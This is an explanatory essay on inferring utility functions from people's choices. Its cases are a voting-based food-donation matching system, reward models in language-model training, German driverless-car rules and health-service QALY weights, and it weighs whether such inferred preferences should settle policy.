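412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. A dispatcher picks an organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day one dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. When researchers began working with the charity, 20 per cent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations, largely because dispatchers chose whichever recipients were convenient.

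Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building a recommendation system for a charity that matches food donations with recipient organisations. The voters were all three of the charity's staff who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Everyone except the staff had signed up after an email from the charity. Nearly all the voters were white. The people who would eat the food had no vote. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them, partly because the charity had no contact details for the people receiving the food.

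Each voter saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients, described by factors such as travel time, local poverty, the number of people served and the time since the last donation. The researchers fitted a linear probit model to each voter's choices. Voters could also write their own scoring rule, giving points for each factor. Thirteen of them then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their fitted models.

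Noothigattu and colleagues, citing an early manuscript about the project, put the accuracy of these models at roughly 90 per cent. The published average is lower. Lee and colleagues tested the models of 14 voters on 50 new comparisons each and found an average accuracy of 83 per cent, with a range of 56 to 94. The voters' own scoring rules averaged 78 per cent. Part of the difference between the models and the rules may come from timing, since many voters trained their model after writing their rule.

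Fifteen voters saw graphs of two models, their own rule and one fitted to their comparisons, and chose one to represent them without being told which was which. Ten chose the fitted model. One man chose his own rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A member of staff had a rule that favoured poor areas, but her comparisons gave more weight to travel time because they reminded her of her daily work. She chose the fitted model, which was also more accurate, because she found it more realistic.

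For each donation, every voter's model ranks the eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. All but one voter wanted some groups to have more influence than others. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Because there were only three staff, each one's model counted about five times as much as a recipient's and eight times as much as a donor's. The dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, the main reasons for recommending each one and how each group ranked it, then makes the decision.

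In interviews, all the voters said that being included made the system and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy, and almost all wanted a human dispatcher to keep the final say. Staff learned that some volunteers cared less about driving distance than staff had assumed. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. The people interviewed had helped to build the system and were talking to the researchers behind it, so their views are weak evidence of how an outsider would judge it.

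To estimate the effect on distribution, Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the system's choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is equal and 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
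| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The fall in inequality is weak evidence that the votes helped, because picking recipients at random gave an even lower index of 32. The models also take account of recent donations, so an organisation tends to drop down the rankings after it receives one. A more impressive result is that the system sent food to poorer areas without longer drives. But the replay checked only whether a recipient was open and took that type of food. In practice, the recipient might have turned the donation down, or the dispatcher might have picked another name from the list.

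Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system, but dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue later received a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, on a platform that food charities share. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* traces the tool to research with Lee. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves others up the list if they are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. The description doesn't mention votes by stakeholders' models. The tool also leaves out local food insecurity, because the data have gaps in some regions. It therefore uses some of the factors that the voters had weighed, but apparently not the weights inferred from their choices.

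In *People over algorithms*, Ridge reports for the platform that deliveries have doubled since the tool's launch at the quarter of sites with the fewest. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this increase the tool caused. Sites selected for a low count in one period tend to have a higher count in the next even without such a tool, and the total number of deliveries may have grown.

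Researchers still use the voters' answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) draws on 45 comparisons from each of 19 participants. That use may be of little benefit to the participants, who did up to five sessions of work. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing tangible.

### Deciding what a language model learns to say

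The voting system for driverless cars would have used an inferred utility function to decide who lives, but only as a last resort, and it remained a proof of concept. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, already rely more heavily on such a function.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, raters see a question with two possible answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which is a utility function for answers. The reward model is usually a pooled logit model, with rewards in place of utilities. Developers then train the language model to give answers with higher rewards.

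The inference is the same as with the kidney patients, except that nobody lists the features. A neural network turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, and a final step turns that list into a score. Freedman and colleagues could keep race out of their patient descriptions, but a developer can't easily exclude a feature from text, because a single choice of words may carry information about tone, politics and social background.

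Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) prove in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a more detailed representation of the text isn't always better. If the representation recorded only how polite an answer is, two equally polite answers would have to get the same reward, even if most raters preferred one. Adding detail lets the reward model tell the answers apart, but it also exposes more cycles in the raters' combined preferences, which no set of scores can fit. In experiments that included three sets of real preferences, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

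Training can also exaggerate what the raters said. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e<sup>k × reward</sup>,

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the model chooses only between these two, it gives answer A 60 per cent of the time when k is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when k is 10. The raters were divided, but a user would almost never see the answer that 40 per cent of them preferred. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training can magnify small errors in the rewards in the same way.

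The preferences a reward model reflects depend first on who the raters are. They are a small subset of the people whose preferences the model is supposed to capture, and developers have to assume that the raters' judgements carry over to other users, questions and answers. A pooled model also treats disagreements between raters as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this works well on tasks where raters mostly agree, but people of different backgrounds and cultures often differ on what makes a good answer.

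The result also depends on how developers prepare the votes. Many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the rest as noise. Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to his brother. Answer A firmly says no, answer B sets out both sides, and answer C changes the subject. From best to worst, 55 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A pooled model fitted to the full votes would behave like a Borda count and give B the highest reward, because B does well against both alternatives. If developers keep only the majority's choices, A comes first because it beats each of the others by 55 to 45. In this case, using the full votes protects the minority from its least preferred answer, though critics of the Borda count say it rewards blandness.

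Neither treatment is neutral, and a developer may choose one without noticing that it is a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, conclude that machine-learning systems often combine people's preferences in this way "without explicit normative scrutiny". Their arguments and those of Halpern and colleagues are about how the methods work, so we can't tell from them which groups a particular chatbot favours. To find out, a developer could ask separate groups of users to compare the same answers and check whose choices the reward model predicts best.

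### Limits above the function

In all of these systems, other criteria or a person can override the inferred function. The kidney software puts medical compatibility and the number of transplants first. The food system excludes recipients that are closed, and its dispatcher can ignore the whole list. These limits cover matters the voters' answers don't address. Nobody asked the online workers how many patients one young patient is worth, and the stakeholders' models leave out facts a dispatcher might know, such as that one food pantry bakes peach pies.

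The penalty in language-model training is a weaker limit. It restricts how far the model can move from its original behaviour in any direction, but it doesn't rule out any particular answer. Developers who want to forbid some answers need a separate rule or safeguard.

The systems also differ in how easily people can inspect and correct them. Anyone can read the eight kidney scores and object to the order. The food charity's voters could look at a graph of their own weights, and one volunteer who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones decided that size shouldn't count. The reward model has the most authority of these systems but is the hardest for its raters to check, because it has no such list of weights. Developers can test it on chosen pairs of answers, collect new comparisons where it goes wrong and retrain it, but a rater can't look up her own contribution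 and correct it.

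## Whether inferred preferences should settle policy

A health service may know exactly which programme its voters prefer and still have to decide whether that is a good enough reason to fund it. The argument that it is has four premises:

1. Someone has to make the decision.
2. No agreed ethical principle settles it.
3. Where agreed principles run out, people's pooled judgement is the best available substitute.
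4. The fitted utility function represents that judgement.

Noothigattu and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument when they defend their voting system for driverless cars. They think the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions is arguably that no one has formally specified true ethical principles, and they propose pooling people's opinions instead.

Forced choices, pooled models and unstable answers all affect whether the fourth premise is true, which varies from survey to survey. Someone with a perfect model of what voters would choose would still have to defend the first three premises.

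### Decisions that no principle settles

The first premise is hard to deny for a health service with a fixed budget. A service that refuses to compare lives with eyesight will still spend its money, probably according to habit or lobbying.

The premise is less obvious for driverless cars. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report for the German transport minister, argues that choosing between one human life and another depends too much on the situation to be programmed in an "ethically unquestionable" way. But the car will still do something in an accident. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, point out that human drivers react to an accident by reflex, whereas manufacturers can decide a car's reaction in advance. So leaving the matter unregulated is also a decision, and it may lead to deaths that a rule would have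 prevented.

The second premise is too broad. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about which ethical theory is correct, but people with different theories can agree that a hospital should not favour one race. Noothigattu and colleagues allow for this by applying the law before inferred preferences. The premise is more plausible for questions that the law and widely shared principles leave open, such as how many years of blindness are as bad as losing one year of life.

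### From what people choose to what is right

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object to the third premise because a description of what people do or believe can't by itself establish what anyone ought to do. Their example is the argument that few people are honest, and therefore dishonesty is ethical. The conclusion contains a moral claim that the premise doesn't. Likewise, the fact that 69 per cent of voters chose programme A doesn't by itself show that the service should fund it.

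The premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences we observe would make the inference valid, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Designers who screen out bad preferences are relying on their own ethical principles, which they should state and justify.

A defender of voting can offer a narrower premise. Where the law and agreed principles permit several options, a public body should choose the one that the people it serves would choose after proper consideration. This is a moral claim about who is entitled to decide, like the one that justifies elections. The winner of an election is entitled to take office even if another candidate was better. Kim and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it shows that the argument depends on a moral premise that surveys can't establish.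 Anyone who relies on the narrower premise also has to give up the claim that the most popular option is the right one.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish fitted utilities from utility in utilitarian philosophy, which measures something valuable in itself, such as happiness. A fitted utility measures only what people prefer, and those preferences may come from prejudice.

They still see a role for facts about what people value. On their account, an ethical principle sets a condition that an action must meet, and observation shows whether the action meets it. For example, if a health service has a duty to relieve suffering, a survey of patients can help it find out which illnesses cause the most. The answers are evidence about suffering, but it is the duty that justifies the policy.

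### Errors that cancel and errors that everyone shares

Another defence of the third premise is that a crowd is more likely to be right than any one person. Noothigattu and colleagues quote *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, in which Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues suggest that combining many people's moral views may produce a morally better system than any individual's. One reason they give is that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate".

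Averaging over many voters reduces idiosyncratic mistakes, but not shared ones. Suppose each voter's weight on some feature equals the right weight, plus a bias that all voters share, plus an individual error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over n voters shrinks the individual errors to about 1/√n but leaves the bias unchanged. With 10,000 voters and a shared bias of 0.3, the analyst would report a standard error of about 0.01 for a weight that is wrong by about 0.3.

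Adding voters can make a majority decision worse. If each of 1,001 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better option, the majority will almost certainly pick it. If a common prejudice lowers each voter's chance to 45 per cent, the majority will pick the better option less than 0.1 per cent of the time, while a single voter chosen at random would pick it 45 per cent of the time.

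The claim about mistakes also assumes that there is a right answer that voters can get wrong. The philosopher John Harris criticized the Moral Machine by comparing it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that this assumes a single true morality for everyone, which is controversial. If moral truth depends on a community's beliefs, as relativists hold, public preferences matter more directly. But then a prejudice shared by the whole community might not count as a mistake, which few people would accept in a policy on kidneys.

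### Filtering out prejudice

Survey designers usually deal with racial prejudice by leaving race out of the scenarios. Kim and colleagues respond that leaving it out is itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting weights neither describe the culture accurately nor have an ethical justification. The inaccuracy needn't matter to a health service, which needs defensible weights more than an accurate description of its voters. The lack of justification is a bigger problem, because removing one prejudice doesn't show that the remaining weights are acceptable.

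Leaving race out of the scenarios may not remove the prejudice. Suppose voters give patients from an ethnic minority a weight of −1 and don't care where patients live. The scenarios mention each patient's district but not their ethnicity. Voters know that the minority makes up 80 per cent of the north and 20 per cent of the south. If they guess ethnicity from those proportions, living in the north gets a weight of about −1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.6 relative to living in the south.

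If the scenarios gave each patient's ethnicity and district, the model could assign the −1 to ethnicity and 0 to the district. The service could then set the weight on ethnicity to zero before scoring any programme. But the service would have to ask voters to choose between patients of different races, and some would refuse or hide their views. The correction also can't remove prejudice that affects a legitimate feature, such as a harsher view of the same drinking habits in poor patients.

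In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose a multi-step method that combines principles with people's judgements, using kidney allocation as the test case. They are concerned with ignorance and confusion as well as bias, and designers cannot remove ignorance or confusion by deleting a feature.

### Answers from people who know little

Harris also complained that the Moral Machine collects "ill informed, unconsidered preferences", which people give as if they were playing a computer game. Paulo and colleagues agree that studies of public morality need high standards, but argue that this is a reason to design the studies well rather than to ignore the public.

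Lack of information can greatly change a weight inferred from people's choices. The disability weight for complete hearing loss, for example, rose more than sixfold after researchers expanded its description. Respondents may have learned more about what deafness involves without changing their values.

The usual remedy is deliberation, in which voters hear from patients and doctors, question them, and discuss the choices with each other before they vote. This can correct factual mistakes, and it forces people to give reasons for preferences they might not want to defend aloud. But it also gives power to whoever picks the speakers, and confident participants may sway the rest.

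A health service could measure how deliberation affects voters' answers by randomly assigning some voters to deliberate first and the others to answer straight away. If the two groups' weights differ, deliberation changed the answers, though not necessarily for the better. The change would be more reassuring if it was largest among people who started with false beliefs about the illnesses.

Deliberation also weakens the democratic argument. Fifty people who have spent a weekend studying blindness no longer think like the public they came from. The service can say that their weights are what people would choose if they knew more, but not that most people now agree with them.

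### Germany's rules for automated driving

German law on driverless cars applies ethical constraints before preferences. The Ethics Commission that wrote the 2017 report was chaired by a former constitutional judge, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Rule 9 of the commission's 20 proposed rules forbids "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable.

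Germany then wrote this ban into law. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires self-driving vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. It came into force almost unchanged in July 2021. A European Union regulation adopted in 2022 also bans fully automated vehicles from weighing lives this way, and requires them to give the protection of people outside the car at least as high a priority as the protection of those inside.

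| Choice | Commission's rules, 2017 | German law, 2021 | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Save humans | Save humans | Strong preference for humans |
| More or fewer lives | No offsetting of victims, but reducing injuries in general may be justifiable | No explicit rule | Strong preference for more lives |
| Young or old | No distinction | No distinction | Strong preference for the young in forced choices, but mixed results when equal treatment is an option |
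| Women or men | No distinction | No distinction | Weak preference for women in forced choices, but equal treatment when it is an option |

The law and the surveys therefore conflict most clearly over age. On gender, most people choose what the law requires when it is one of the options.

The surveys may help settle whether a car should save the greater number of lives, because the law doesn't address the question and the experts disagreed. The commission refused to trade one life against several, but reasoned that programming cars to minimise victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally, since nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. The public seems less torn, as Paulo and colleagues report that 82 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted the car to save more lives even when they could choose to have it ignore the numbers. Jean-François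 Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists, but finds it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to give their views, especially where the specialists disagreed.

Paulo and colleagues would let the majority's judgement decide, except when it targets an identifiable minority. They imagine a population that is 70 per cent elderly voting on whether cars should spare the elderly or the young. Under their exception, a preference for sparing the young is suspect wherever older people are outnumbered. Minority voters can also lose badly under most ways of combining utilities, so an outright ban on choosing by age protects older people in a way that a fitted utility function doesn't.

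The best defence of the surveys is that age differs from race or gender because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that favours the young could therefore treat everyone alike over a whole lifetime. Health services that count QALYs already tend to favour younger patients, because saving a patient's life gains more QALYs if she has 40 years left to live than if she has ten. A defender of the German rule can answer that dividing a budget is different from choosing whom to hit. The surveys can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept that many people would spare the young.

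The law also doesn't prove the preference wrong. As Paulo and colleagues point out, a democracy can change its laws in response to what the public wants, within the limits of constitutional rights. In Germany those limits are tight, since most legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a ban on weighing one life against another.

### Patients or the public

In health policy, the main dispute about whose preferences should count is whether to use those of patients or of the general public. NICE uses the public's values, but critics argue that it should use patients' values instead. The choice matters because people living with an illness or disability often rate their lives more highly than others expect.

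Suppose the public gives blindness a utility of 0.5, while blind people give it 0.8.

| | Public's values | Blind people's values |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing ten years of blindness | 5 QALYs | 2 QALYs |
| Giving a blind person ten more years of life | 5 QALYs | 8 QALYs |
| Programme B, which prevents ten years of blindness for 1,000 people | 5,000 QALYs | 2,000 QALYs |

Programme A, which saves 400 people for ten healthy years each, is worth 4,000 QALYs by either group's values. The public's values therefore favour the sight-saving programme, while blind people's values favour Programme A, so using patients' values doesn't always direct more money to their condition.

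The strongest argument for using patients' answers is that patients know what they are valuing. A sighted person who imagines blindness is likely to think much more about the shock of losing her sight than about her life five years later, when she has learned to read and travel in other ways. If a utility is supposed to measure how good life is in a state of health, her answer is a guess about something that blind people can report directly. Harris made the same objection to uninformed answers.

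The strongest argument for using the public's preferences rather than patients' is that the money is the public's and the choice is about how to share it. Taxpayers who don't know which illness they will get are like people buying insurance, and they have less reason than patients to exaggerate the importance of any one condition. Patients may also rate their own health highly because they have lowered their expectations. A health service that relied on those ratings would spend less on preventing or curing an illness because people had learned to put up with it.

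The strength of that last point depends on why patients rate their lives highly. If a patient has built a good life without sight, her rating is good evidence that blindness is less bad than others fear. But if she has stopped hoping for things she used to value, her rating may understate her loss. A utility score alone doesn't show which is the case, but an interview might.

The two arguments also concern different questions. Patients can better judge what life with an illness is like, while the public has the stronger claim to decide how to divide a common budget. A health service can respect both claims by having patients write or correct the descriptions that public voters see. It can also score its programmes with each group's values to see whether the choice of programme depends on whose values it uses.

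### Fixing the utilities in advance

The main alternative to inferring utilities is to base them on expert judgment or a theory, which still requires value choices. Someone has to decide what utility to assign to a year of blindness, unless saving life always comes first under the theory, in which case eyesight has no weight whenever a life is at stake.

Experts may know more than voters about illness, but there is little evidence that they make better moral judgements. Paulo and colleagues cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman that found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes moral judgements less sensitive to the order and wording of cases. Kim and colleagues discuss a program that learned general principles from professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases. They object that nobody can check whether ethicists tend to be right without already knowing the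 correct principles, and anyone who knew those could use them directly. Such a program also still infers principles from votes, though from far fewer people.

Fixed rules are easier to contest on moral grounds than weights fitted to people's choices. The German ban on personal features is one sentence long, and a critic who thinks age should count can say why and ask parliament to change it. The commission also wanted the guidance for programming cars to be public and open to review by an independent body. A critic of a fitted weight on age can challenge the sample, the wording or the statistical model, if she has the data and the skill. But if she says the weight is unjust, the analyst can only answer that people chose that way, and nobody has to defend the number because no individual voter picked it.

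This contrast depends partly on the form of the function. The 20 or so deductions in an EQ-5D value set are as easy to read as any expert's list, but a neural network that scores a chatbot's answers is harder to interpret. Expert weights can be just as hard to challenge if a panel publishes them without its reasons.

Fixed rules are better for prohibitions. A ban on using race protects people even when most voters would use it, and it doesn't change with the next survey. Inferred utilities are better for deciding how much of one good to give up for another, where principles rarely determine the amount and experts have no special authority. Published weights for blindness, for example, differ more than threefold, and a panel that picked one would be substituting its own judgement for the public's.

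A health service can therefore fix in advance which features must not count, and infer the rates of exchange between the others. It can also make those rates easier to contest by publishing the value at which its decision would change, which is 0.4 for programmes A and B. An opponent then only has to argue that averting a year of blindness is worth more than 0.4 of a year of life, which she can do without understanding the probit model or disputing the exact estimate. If the fitted weight is 0.195, she has to defend a weight more than twice as large. If it is 0.38, the votes hardly favour either programme, and the service should be ready to defend its choice on other grounds.
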